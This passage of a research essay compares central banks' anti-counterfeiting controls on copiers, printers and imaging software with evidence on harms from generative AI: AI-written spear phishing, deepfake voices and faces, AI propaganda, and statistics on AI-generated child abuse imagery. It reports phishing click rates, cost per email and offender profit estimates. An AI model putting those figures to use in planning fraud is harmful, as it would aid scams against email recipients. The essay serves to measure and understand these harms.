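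The group chose Digimarc, an American company that made digital watermarks, which are slight variations in an image that software can detect but people do not notice. The company told the group in June 1998 that software could act when someone scanned a note, opened the file or printed it. Members liked the idea but had doubts about how well the software would resist hackers, how quickly it would spread and how much it would cost. The first trial phase was due to end that November, too late for the earliest euro notes.

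On 8 May 2000 the G10 governors authorised the study group to develop a system against counterfeiting on personal computers (Bank for International Settlements, *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors*, 2000). The Bank for International Settlements announced the result, the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), in March 2004 (*Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*, 2004). By then the study group had become the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group.

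Manufacturers had been installing the system for some time. *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a confidential draft for officials, puts the number of devices already carrying it in the millions, and the group expected tens of millions by the end of 2003. According to the draft, experts had selected the system because banks could easily add it to their notes, it worked across many currencies and computer companies could adopt it widely. Foster (2004), a Federal Reserve official, wrote that all major inkjet suppliers were cooperating and adding the controls to their products in stages.

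When a user tries to copy a protected note, the program stops and displays a message that it does not support unauthorised processing of banknotes. It then directs the user to a website on the rules for reproducing currency, according to Mitchell in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*. The group's original statement promised that the system could not track anyone's use of a computer, so it should produce no record of who tried to copy a note.

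Most users first heard of the system through Adobe's image-editing program, Photoshop CS. In January 2004 customers complained on Adobe's forum that the program would not open pictures of money, and Adobe acknowledged that it had included the control at the central banks' request. MacTech's *Photoshop CS uses anti-counterfeiting technology* (2004) reported that Digimarc had confirmed writing the code under contract to the banks. GCN (2004) reported that the banks' group had asked Adobe not to publicise the control.

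Murdoch, another Cambridge researcher, tested images and found that Photoshop did not detect banknotes by Kuhn's rings, although many people had assumed it did. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro, a competing program, gave the same results on borderline images, and the detection code contained the abbreviation "DMRC", Digimarc's stock-market symbol. Both software companies told customers that including the code was optional, and that the companies had never seen its source code or the details of how it worked.

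Murdoch also concluded that the detector's designers had preferred missing some banknotes to blocking innocent pictures, and could not produce a single false alarm. Adobe had rejected earlier versions because they raised too many. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers open 10 million images a day, of which 100 show banknotes. A detector that wrongly blocks one image in 10,000 would stop about 1,000 innocent pictures a day, or ten for every banknote. A voluntary control has to be very cautious about blocking images, because a software company loses customers over false alarms but loses nothing directly when a counterfeiter gets through.

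### The yellow dots that identify a printer

The third control helps police find the machine used to copy a note, but does not prevent the copying. In 1995 Armand described a tracing system already in use for colour copiers, and *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on government documents, dates its start to about 1993.

Police scanned a suspect note into a program called BITMAP, which read the code and identified the manufacturer. A contact person at that company then looked up the individual machine. In 1997 the Japanese association proposed charging each country 500,000 yen for the program, in draft papers that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) forwarded to the Secret Service. The association expected to spend about 29 million yen over six years, roughly $240,000 at the time. By 1998 about 23 countries were receiving the software.

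In October 2005, the public learned what the code contained. Researchers led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, had compared test pages that supporters printed on Xerox DocuColor machines. The yellow dots are less than a millimetre wide and repeat across the page, and readers can see them only with magnification or blue light. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that their positions encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Xerox had said that only the Secret Service could read the code.

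A serial number identifies a machine, not the person who used it. Dutch police admitted in 2004 that they traced printers through the chain of sellers, according to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints*. If the last recorded buyer is a copy shop or a university, the date and time help investigators find out who was there.

Armand wrote that the manufacturers had developed the code voluntarily, whereas EFF stated that they had done so at the Secret Service's request. *Printers and Privacy*, a 2005 legal commentary from FindLaw, repeated a press report that some colour printers had carried such codes for nearly two decades. Manufacturers may therefore have been marking pages well before the banks' study group was formed and arranged a common way to read the codes.

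### Why the controls were feasible

Few companies had to agree to the controls. One trade association covered all colour-copier production in 1995, and a handful of firms made most inkjet printers. The companies also had reason to cooperate, because governments might otherwise have restricted their products. Armand's committee thought countries might one day need laws against importing copiers and scanners without controls, and set up a group of experts to examine the legal questions.

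Banknotes were also unusually simple objects to protect. A currency has only a few designs, all genuine notes of one design look the same, and few people have a lawful reason to reproduce one at full size. A detector therefore does not have to judge whether a picture is harmful or what the user intends.

Central banks also control the design of genuine notes. They can put the same mark on every new note, so a detector only has to find a signal that its designers chose. Without a mark, software would have to recognise every design and would be more likely to confuse a banknote with a share certificate or an advertisement.

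The banks also agreed on how to share the costs. A printer sold in one country can copy another country's notes, so each bank gains from controls that other banks pay for. From 1999 the study group's members contributed in proportion to national income, and all of them paid for every project, even those that would not benefit them directly. The sums were small. In 1998 the group budgeted £350,000 for the period to mid-2000 and provisionally set aside another $1.5 million for Digimarc.

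The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group has since grown from 27 central banks in 2004, by Murdoch's count, to 35 central banks and note-printing authorities. The members listed in its *Frequently Asked Questions* come mostly from Europe and include neither China nor India. Digimarc's contract runs to the end of 2029. The company reported in 2026 that a $1.8 million budget cut by the central banks had reduced its service revenue to $14.1 million in 2025. The central banks therefore paid at most that amount for this work, or about $400,000 per member on average. This excludes what manufacturers spend on installing and testing the control. The average member pays little for it compared with the roughly C$6 million that Canada spent on developing a single new $10 note.

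Some of these conditions were weaker for software than for copiers. The banks owned the common mark, so any company could build its own detector. Digimarc had used its own intellectual property for the watermark, and in 1998 members worried about who would own the result. The rules for the euro already required that no feature depend on a single supplier.

Anyone can also write an imaging program, but few companies can build a copier. In 2004 the European Central Bank asked for EU rules requiring manufacturers and importers to include the system, according to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. The Chaos Computer Club's *21C3 Schedule Release 1.1.7*, the programme of a hackers' congress that year, listed a talk on what such a rule would mean for free and open-source software, whose developers publish their code and so cannot easily include a secret component.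 The central banks' group still describes adoption as voluntary, and says a number of countries are considering legislation, import restrictions or preferences in public purchasing.

### What the controls cost in secrecy, privacy and lawful use

Central banks kept the systems secret because they feared that counterfeiters would learn to defeat them. The Bank of Canada's *Media Enquiry regarding CDS* (2004) records that in January 2004 an official declined to tell the Associated Press about the technology, the companies taking part, their share of the market or the member banks. The banks and companies had expected the systems to be discovered. In *Cat's out of the bag*, Foster (2004) told colleagues that events were "unfolding much as we anticipated" and forwarded a message from Kevin Connor, an Adobe manager, saying that the online outcry had taken longer than expected.

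The secrecy probably achieved less than the banks had hoped. Outsiders described the ring pattern about six years after copiers were due to include it, and Photoshop customers noticed the CDS within months of buying the program. Yet central banks have kept paying for the system for more than twenty years since. Casual counterfeiters use whatever equipment they have and give up easily, so a control can deter them even if they know it exists. Secrecy matters more against skilled offenders, who are most likely to study the system.

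Secrecy was also a problem for customers, who had unknowingly bought products that restricted them. CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* reported that scores of them were angry. Adobe replied that the technology would have minimal impact on honest customers.

Photoshop's control had a small effect on lawful use. American law allows one-sided colour reproductions of a banknote if they are less than three quarters or more than one and a half times its actual size. Connor's draft statement for customers admitted that Photoshop would block scans of notes even when the intended use was legal. It advised customers to ask their central bank, the authority that had requested the control, for official images that the program would open, and to complain to the bank if it did not provide them.

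The yellow dots raised a more serious objection, because they mark every page, not just copies of banknotes. Lee Tien, a lawyer at EFF, pointed out that dissidents have long depended on anonymous leaflets, and that the dots make it easier for a government to find whoever printed them. The Secret Service said it used the information only in counterfeiting investigations, but EFF noted that no law prevented other uses. A Dutch minister agreed that manufacturers should tell customers about the dots but did not require it.

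The use of printer dots spread beyond counterfeiting. In 2003 the Council of the European Union backed a centre at Europol, the EU's police agency, to collect information decoded from the dots. By 2007 Europol was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. Those documents may have included forged identity papers, which many people would consider a proper target. But the central banks had justified the system as a way to stop banknote counterfeiting, and neither parliaments nor the public had debated a wider use.

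### Did the ring pattern and the tracing codes reduce counterfeiting?

American records allow a rough comparison between copiers, which had controls from the 1990s, and inkjet printers, which had none until about 2003. The 2005 figures include both passed and seized notes in the United States.

| Equipment | Controls in the 1990s | Fakes, 1992 | Fakes, fiscal 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers (2005 figure includes laser printers) | Tracing code from about 1993, ring detector from about 1996 | $6–8 million | $2.9 million |
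| Inkjet printers | None | Almost none | $35.1 million |

Copier fakes fell by at least half in cash terms, although colour copiers and laser printers had become much cheaper and more common. The controls may have contributed, but there is reason to doubt that they were the main cause. Inkjet printers were cheaper still, so offenders would have moved to them even without the controls. It is also unclear whether any American note before the $20 of 2003 carried a mark that copiers could recognise. If none did, the ring detector cannot explain the decline in copies of American notes before then.

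Even if the controls did drive counterfeiters away from copiers, an office worker could use a home printer instead. The total value of digital fakes rose from $6–8 million to $38 million over the same period. A control on one kind of machine therefore prevents little harm while another cheap machine can do the same job. The banks foresaw this in 1995, but the control for home equipment came about eight years later. Most of the growth in American inkjet counterfeiting happened in between.

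The little evidence about the tracing codes comes mostly from individual cases. *Forensic Evidence Relative to Canon Full-Colour Photocopies* (Shell, 1999) describes how investigators identified the copier behind a set of counterfeit notes. In its 1997 request for payment, the Japanese association claimed that its decoding software had been "proved" to prevent counterfeiting effectively, but gave no figures. In the covering letter, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing gave the software's "limited usage" as one reason it considered the fee reasonable.

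A secret code also cannot deter people who do not know about it. Until newspapers and EFF publicised the dots in 2004 and 2005, the codes could reduce counterfeiting only by helping police catch offenders. In the United States, they could have helped in few cases. Of the 3,717 counterfeiting arrests in fiscal 2005, 3,345 involved notes printed on inkjets. If only copiers and laser printers carried the codes, as EFF's findings suggest, tracing could have contributed to at most 372 arrests, and some of those involved printing presses.

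### Did the Counterfeit Deterrence System reduce counterfeiting?

In 2006 the National Research Council concluded that controls of this kind "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but would not stop a determined hacker. Its committee rated the CDS as a strong deterrent to hobbyists, a weak one to petty criminals and no obstacle to professionals. It based these ratings on reasoning about each group's equipment and skills, not on measurements.

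The ratings imply a modest effect on losses, because hobbyists are numerous but make few notes. In early inkjet cases involving $20 notes, from 1992 and 1993, batches of fewer than 32 notes accounted for 43 per cent of the notes. As a rough estimate, if the same proportion held in 2005 and the CDS stopped every small batch but no larger ones, it would have prevented about $12.5 million of the $29.2 million in inkjet notes passed that year, or 22 per cent of all passed counterfeits. The true figure must have been lower, since many machines did not yet have the control.

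A saving of $12.5 million over several years would be worth having, but it could easily have gone unnoticed in the total value of passed fakes, which rose by almost $20 million between fiscal 2003 and fiscal 2005 alone.

Later figures show no clear break in the trend. The value of digital fakes recovered in the United States rose from $38 million in fiscal 2005 to roughly $53 million in fiscal 2013, when they still made up nearly 60 per cent of the total. That is a rise of about 17 per cent after inflation, but a fall of about the same size relative to the value of currency in circulation. Growth was slower than in the 1990s, but it had already slowed by 1998, years before the CDS. Police made more than 3,600 arrests in fiscal 2013, according to Nextgov, almost the same number as in 2005.

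A high digital share does not prove that the CDS failed, because the share also depends on how many fakes presses make, and the digital total might have grown much faster without the CDS. But the figure does rule out the strongest claim for the system, that it made ordinary printers useless to counterfeiters. One offender Nextgov described had pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 in fakes over two years with a Hewlett-Packard printer.

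Old equipment explains part of this. If owners replaced a fifth of their remaining older machines each year, about a third of the machines in use in 2004 would still have been in use in 2009, and about 13 per cent in 2013. That could explain a weak effect in the first few years but hardly a 60 per cent share nine years later, unless counterfeiters kept old machines much longer than other people. American notes without the watermark also remained legal tender, and shops still accepted them. Petty criminals, on whom the National Research Council expected little effect, probably also produced much of the counterfeit value.

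No published study appears to separate the effect of the CDS from the effects of redesigned notes, police work and the declining use of cash. The 2007 American study of future banknotes identified the underlying problem, which is that nobody can count a fake that a person tried and failed to print. The National Academies' *Understanding Counterfeiting* describes a flow model in which "technology stoppers" lower the rate at which counterfeiters produce notes, and the fakes they prevent go into a "virtual" store that holds no actual notes. The committee recommended measuring the model's other quantities, for instance by running controlled experiments on how often cash handlers accept a fake.

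Researchers could estimate the effect indirectly with a regression like the Reserve Bank of Australia's, testing whether inkjet fakes fell faster for notes with the watermark than for notes without it. They would need to know which notes carried the watermark and what share of printers and programs could detect it each year. Central banks have kept much of this information confidential to protect the system, which also prevents outsiders from evaluating it. The promise not to track users rules out counting blocked attempts. Visits to the website that blocked users see would be a crude substitute, since many visitors are curious or have a lawful purpose.

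Recent trends do not settle the question either. Canada's central bank belongs to the group, yet recorded inkjet fakes in Canada rose sevenfold in 2025, perhaps largely because of a few raids. Offenders in Europe can order counterfeit notes instead of making them, and controls on home printers and imaging software have no effect on that trade. Between June and November 2025, authorities seized 379 parcels containing more than 7 million counterfeit notes and coins (Corbin, 2026, *Fake Currency from China Seized in Operation Decoy Crackdown*).

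## Experiments on how much generative media help an offender

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how often people fall for AI-made emails, voices, faces, videos and propaganda. Most measure the share of fakes that succeed, and a few also measure the cost of a fake, which affects how many one offender can make. The experiments provide almost no evidence on the number of offenders or the loss from each success.

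### Success per attempt: deceptive emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, and spear phishing tailors the email to one recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Twelve per cent clicked the link in an ordinary scam email, compared with 54 per cent for human experts' emails, 54 per cent for fully automated AI emails and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had checked.

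In an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, with 112 participants, the best emails by human writers had a click rate of 79 per cent, against 44 per cent for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. AI seemed to have caught up by the later experiment, but that experiment's groups of about 25 people were too small to establish a tie. The true click rates for the AI and expert emails could have differed by more than 20 percentage points in either direction. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the later study, reports the same click rates, so it is not a test of newer models despite its date.

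*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 7,741 staff at a German university, run as part of its regular phishing training. A web search found public information about roughly half of the staff. Most of that half received an email tailored to them by AI. A researcher used the same kind of information to write individual emails to 100 others, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining staff received one of two generic emails, one written by AI and the other by a person.

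| Email | Number delivered | Clicked, all recipients | Clicked, recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 3,177 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Human, personalised | 99 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| AI, generic | 1,735 | 3.7% | about 7% |
| Human, generic | 1,918 | 4.1% | about 5% |

The paper gives the first rate as 10.0 per cent, which is a share of emails sent rather than delivered, and concludes that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. But most recipients of the generic emails had no public information available about them, and such people clicked less often even on the same email. The last column, which compares similar recipients, implies that AI personalisation raised the click rate by about half compared with the generic AI email and doubled it compared with the generic human one. The generic figures in that column are rough, because each comes from about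 300 people.

Human writers did more than twice as well as AI in this test, whereas Heiding and colleagues found no difference. The human standard was higher because the German researcher wrote to each person separately, while the experts in the earlier study sent one email to their whole group. The AI was also weaker. Czybik and colleagues used small open models that run on one graphics card, to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it compiled better profiles of them. They regard 10 per cent as a lower bound because they had warned the staff that a phishing exercise was coming.

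How much the tool helps depends on who uses it. A skilled writer gains nothing per email and may do worse, while someone who would otherwise send ordinary spam gains a lot. The size of that gain is uncertain because ordinary phishing emails vary widely in how well they work. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an older experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which eight kinds of conventional phishing email averaged 13.3 per cent, but one that threatened students' course registration reached 37.3 per cent. A study that used that email as its baseline would have found a much smaller gain from AI.

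### Success per attempt: voices, faces and videos

A deepfake is a synthetic voice, image or video that passes for a genuine recording. *As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, and also covered AI-written text. People told real from fake correctly 55.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They did best with voices (62 per cent), followed by videos (57), images (53) and text (52), but the uncertainty is too wide to distinguish any of these results reliably from guessing. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments on still faces and found 56.1 per cent accuracy, slightly but reliably above chance.

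These averages combine very different fakes. *Is this real?* cites earlier video tests with results anywhere from 58 to 89 per cent. Tests of newer systems disagree just as much:

- Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated an online game from 2021 in which players hear a clip and decide whether it is real. The first round had 472 players and 13 voice systems, and the second had 1,768 players and 138 systems.
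- *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* describes a test of faces that ChatGPT had made.
- Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real.
- *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports how 195 people judged deepfake videos.

| Material | Source | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised |
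|---|---|---|---|
| Voices, 2021 | Müller and Choong | 73% | 73% |
| Voices, 2026 | Müller and Choong | 71% | 64% |
| ChatGPT faces | *AI-generated images of familiar faces* | 20% | 62% |
| Videos generated from text alone | Sarfraz and colleagues | 43% | 64% |
| Deepfake videos | *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 79% |

In the test, a fake succeeds if people fail to recognise it as fake. Fake voices succeeded 27 per cent of the time in 2021 and 29 per cent in 2026, so five years of progress barely raised the average success rate. Fakes from commercial voice services, which are the easiest for an ordinary person to use, succeeded 39 per cent of the time.

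The larger change in the voice game was in how often players rejected genuine recordings, which rose from 27 per cent in 2021 to 36 per cent in 2026. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of real speech. At least some of the genuine recordings in the second round were different, which may explain part of the change. If the distrust is real, it harms people with honest recordings, much as Canadians were harmed when shops refused their genuine $100 notes.

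The results for faces conflict. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on five generators. Before any training, people who judged one image at a time were right about 57 per cent of the time with StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, and about 78 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5. Newer images looked too polished, which untrained people noticed more easily than the small local flaws of older ones. Yet participants in the ChatGPT test recognised only a fifth of the fakes. The two tests used different generated images and genuine photographs, so the figures probably depend on those choices as much as on the generator. An offender can also make many portraits and use only the most convincing, which would succeed more often than typical ones.

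Participants in these tests know that some items are fake and are trying to find them, unlike people scrolling through their phones or serving a queue of customers. The inattention that lets crude $20 notes pass would also help a poor deepfake. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 973 American adults to judge everyday videos, half of them from recent generators, and they were right 62.5 per cent of the time. On average, participants predicted their own scores almost exactly, but those who were too certain of individual judgements were also more willing to share the videos.

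Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the same person as the original about 80 per cent of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its listeners did not know the speakers, and that partners and friends may be harder to fool. Results with strangers' voices may therefore exaggerate how often a clone would deceive a parent or spouse.

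Most detection tests also cannot measure marginal risk, because they compare AI fakes with genuine material or older AI fakes, and rarely with a human mimic or a retouched photograph. They can show that a fake is convincing, but not how much more convincing it is than one the offender could have made before.

### Success per attempt: propaganda

Experiments on persuasion usually do include human-written text for comparison. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a preregistered study, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed Americans either real articles by foreign propagandists or articles by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then asked whether they agreed with the propaganda's main claim. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive. When a fluent English speaker improved the instructions to GPT-3 or selected its best articles, its articles were under some conditions as persuasive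 as the originals.

GPT-3 is now several generations old, and later studies have mostly found that AI persuades as well as people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert group's review of research, concludes that AI is at least as convincing as non-experts and can match experts in written text. In one study it cites, conversations with AI shifted people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people. The report also notes that larger models persuade better.

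Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments, with 53,977 participants, covers communication more generally. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on people's stated intentions. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), chatbots were about as persuasive as a video made by people, both immediately and five weeks later. The video probably had an advantage because it lasted three minutes, several times longer than a normal campaign advertisement.

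A small drop in people's average accuracy at spotting falsehoods can mean a proportionally larger rise in the share that deceives them. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They scored 0.92 on false tweets written by people and 0.89 on false tweets written by GPT-3. If those scores are the shares of tweets judged correctly, participants were fooled by 8 per cent of the human-written false tweets and 11 per cent of the GPT-3 ones, an increase of more than a third.

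Most of these studies measure whether people agree with a statement soon after reading a message, which doesn't show that they would vote differently. There is especially little evidence on the effects of deepfakes. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched 2,004 papers and found only 22 studies of how watching deepfakes affects beliefs, memories or behaviour.

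### Defenders who learn

Training improves detection, but usually not by much. In the pooled results, training and other help raised accuracy to about 65 per cent across all media and 62 per cent for faces. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reports that feedback raised the accuracy of 110 people on one set of deepfake videos from 63.3 to 68.0 per cent, but their confidence still exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points.

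Guo and colleagues obtained larger gains by teaching people the typical flaws of one generator. Accuracy on single GPT-5 faces rose from 82 to 94 per cent. General training did not improve accuracy on GPT-5 faces, and it reduced accuracy on images from another recent generator from 88 to 81 per cent because participants began to reject genuine photographs. The researchers retested 342 participants five months later and found no significant loss. But a central bank chooses the features it teaches the public to check and can keep them in place for years, whereas the flaws in a synthetic face depend on the offender's tool and may be absent from the next version.

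Staff at the German university may also have learned from experience. Two ordinary training emails drew clicks from 5.3 and 7.0 per cent of recipients in 2024, and a similar one drew 4.1 per cent in the later experiment, although holidays and unused accounts could explain part of the fall. If staff had become better at recognising familiar templates, that protected them less against personalised emails. The university's spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages.

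Labelling propaganda as AI-generated does not appear to weaken it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports this result, and the 2025 chatbot experiments likewise found no significant difference in persuasiveness between chatbots that identified themselves as AI and those that posed as people.

### Cost per fake, and how many an offender can make

The experiments show more clearly that generative tools save an offender time and money than that they make attacks succeed more often. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write one tailored email by hand, whereas their automated tool did it for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues took seven minutes by hand, whereas their system used 45 seconds of computing, which cost less than three cents.

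AI emails can therefore be worse than human ones and still do more harm. The researcher at the German university took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which produced 24 clicks. One graphics card could generate about 930 emails in that time and, at the AI emails' 10.4 per cent success rate, produce about 97 clicks. Each click would cost the offender about 29 cents, compared with about $17 for a human writer paid the average American wage or $2.60 for one paid the average Russian wage, the two rates that Heiding and colleagues use. To bring the total back to 24 clicks, defenders would have to cut the AI emails' success rate to about 2.6 per cent, below that of the generic emails.

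This calculation assumes that the offender does not run out of people to email and that recipients do not become more careful as the number of emails grows. Quercioli and Smith's model of counterfeiting predicts that recipients would become more careful, but not by enough to undo the increase.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits, assuming that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payment averaging $136. At a click rate of 54 per cent, each email sent would bring in about $1.72. A human expert who spent half an hour on each email would earn $31 an hour less than in an average American job, while an offender with the automated tool would earn $66 an hour more.

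The comparison is unfair to the expert, because in the experiment one expert email went to a group of about 25 people. If the half hour is spread over 25 recipients, the expert earns about $52 an hour more than in an ordinary job, not far behind the AI. Automation therefore matters most when there are many targets with too little in common for one email to suit them all.

Building the tool also takes work, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours worth $16,120. An offender in a low-wage country would recover that after emailing about 10,200 people. This upfront cost is the same kind of barrier as the $40,000 copier of 1985, and it mostly keeps out people who want to commit only a few frauds. An offender who gets a finished tool from someone else avoids building it, just as Canadian counterfeiters who traded image files avoided the work of preparing them.

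Cheaper tools matter less for propaganda than for fraud. *Generative propaganda* examines a state-backed website before and after it adopted AI, and finds that the tools helped it publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. But the site still had to attract readers, which Simon and Altay emphasise as the bottleneck, whereas a fraudster can email a target directly. A finding that AI does as well as a person therefore suggests more added harm in fraud than in politics.

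### How many people offend, and how much each victim loses

None of these experiments shows whether a tool would draw in people who would not otherwise offend. The researchers built the systems and sent the messages themselves, and they mostly compared AI with experts or with existing scam emails. In a more relevant test, people without the necessary skills would try to produce a fake with and without the tool. That would show what newcomers could do, though not how many would want to do it.

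An experiment on banknotes in 1995 would have had the same limitation. Shop assistants would probably have spotted an inkjet $20 note more easily than a press-printed one, and the researchers would have concluded that the new tool was no better than the old one. That result would not have predicted the surge in inkjet notes that followed.

The email experiments also do not measure the loss from each success, because they stop at the click. Recipients landed on a harmless page, so the researchers did not learn how many would have entered a password or sent money. Heiding and colleagues took their 2.35 per cent conversion rate from legitimate online marketing because they found no credible figure for fraud. At the lowest rate they considered, 0.6 per cent, automated phishing would pay less than an average American job but more than an average Russian one.

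## Reported harm from generative media

Hotlines, police forces and election monitors record what offenders did, so their records can help with the questions that experiments leave open. Their figures are harder to use than the Secret Service's, which covered three decades and used one clear unit, the passed note. The main child-protection hotlines began counting AI-made images only in 2023, the FBI has no figures for AI-related complaints before 2025, and each body counts something different.

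Sexual abuse images, fraud and political deception all existed before generative AI, so a rise in the share involving AI is not enough to show added harm. The same was true of the rising share of counterfeit notes made digitally.

### Sexual images of children

Offenders traded sexual images of children in very large numbers before AI could make any. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and works to remove them, recorded 449,298 in 2025. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* attributes 4,586 of these, or about 1 per cent, to AI. The share is higher for video, at about 5 per cent of the 63,682 videos confirmed that year in IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

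The measured growth of AI-generated child sexual abuse material depends on what is counted. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which may cover many images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts images and videos together and gives a rise of 14 per cent. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives the number of videos, which rose from 13 to 3,443. The table compares these figures, with approximate 2024 totals calculated backwards from the 14 per cent rise.

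| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| AI still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | Down 35% |

Still images fell by about a third in the year that video rose sharply, so part of the growth in video was probably a switch from AI images to AI video. The number of reports more than doubled, but the average number of items per report fell from 36 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The IWF notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child. A few such sets can therefore change the yearly total substantially, as large raids do for seized banknotes.

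IWF assessed 6,310 still images as AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026, its latest figure. That is 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a bdnews24 article. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in IWF's own data, but the gap is too small to matter much. More importantly, 2025 was a low year for still images. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600, nearly three times the 2025 total but only 80 per cent above 2024, which is still fast growth.

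The counts probably miss a growing share of AI images. IWF's analysts used to recognise them by their polished look, but in 2025 many were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. Analysts now often identify an image as synthetic only because they already know the child it depicts, so they may count an AI image of a child they have never seen as a real photograph. The AI material is also more severe on average. IWF placed 23 per cent of AI images in the most serious legal category, compared with 15 per cent of other images. For AI videos, the figure was 65 per cent.

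Substitution would mean something different here than for banknotes, because taking an abuse photograph requires abusing a child, whereas generating an image may not involve new abuse. AI images are too small a share of the counts to have displaced many photographs, so there is little evidence that they have reduced abuse in this way. Offenders also often make them from pictures of real victims, whom each new image harms again. IWF believes that viewing AI images makes people more likely to abuse a child in person, but counts of images cannot test this.

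### How many AI-tagged reports concern new images

The most quoted figures come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that runs the CyberTipline. American companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse images must report them to the CyberTipline. NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken at face value, that is a 300-fold rise in two years.

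Most of the 2025 reports did not involve anyone generating an image. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of them to one technology company, which had detected suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. The company's reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. The table gives the breakdown from NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

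| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| One company's finds in training data | 1.1 million |
| Other finds in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating an existing abuse file with AI, without typed instructions | over 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and typed instructions | over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | over 7,000 |
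| Other uses, such as abusive chats | over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to classify | over 133,000 |

About three quarters of the AI-tagged reports concerned training data, and only about one in 200 clearly concerned a person who had generated or possessed a new image. NCMEC also counts 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. In 145,000 of these, someone fed an existing abuse file to an AI tool. Many of these cases may have produced a new image, but the category does not show how many. The 30,000 attempts include an unknown number that failed.

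The number of unclassified reports is also uncertain. NCMEC put it at 133,000 in March 2026, but its *Generative AI (GAI)* puts it at more than 200,000. That revision alone raises the total, excluding the one company's finds, from about 330,000 to about 400,000.

An earlier headline had the same problem. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) compared 440,419 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 with 6,835 a year earlier. The 2025 half-year figure is larger than the whole year's total without the training-data finds, so it must have included many of them. If the other reports arrived evenly through the year, more than half of the 440,419 came from the scans. The announcement also described the increases as representing "children experiencing unthinkable harm", which poorly describes reports that came from a company checking its data.

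Changes in the law also affect the number of reports. In 2024 an American law began to require companies to report child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. Trafficking reports from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the rise directly to the law. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures measure only the level of reporting, not how common a crime is.

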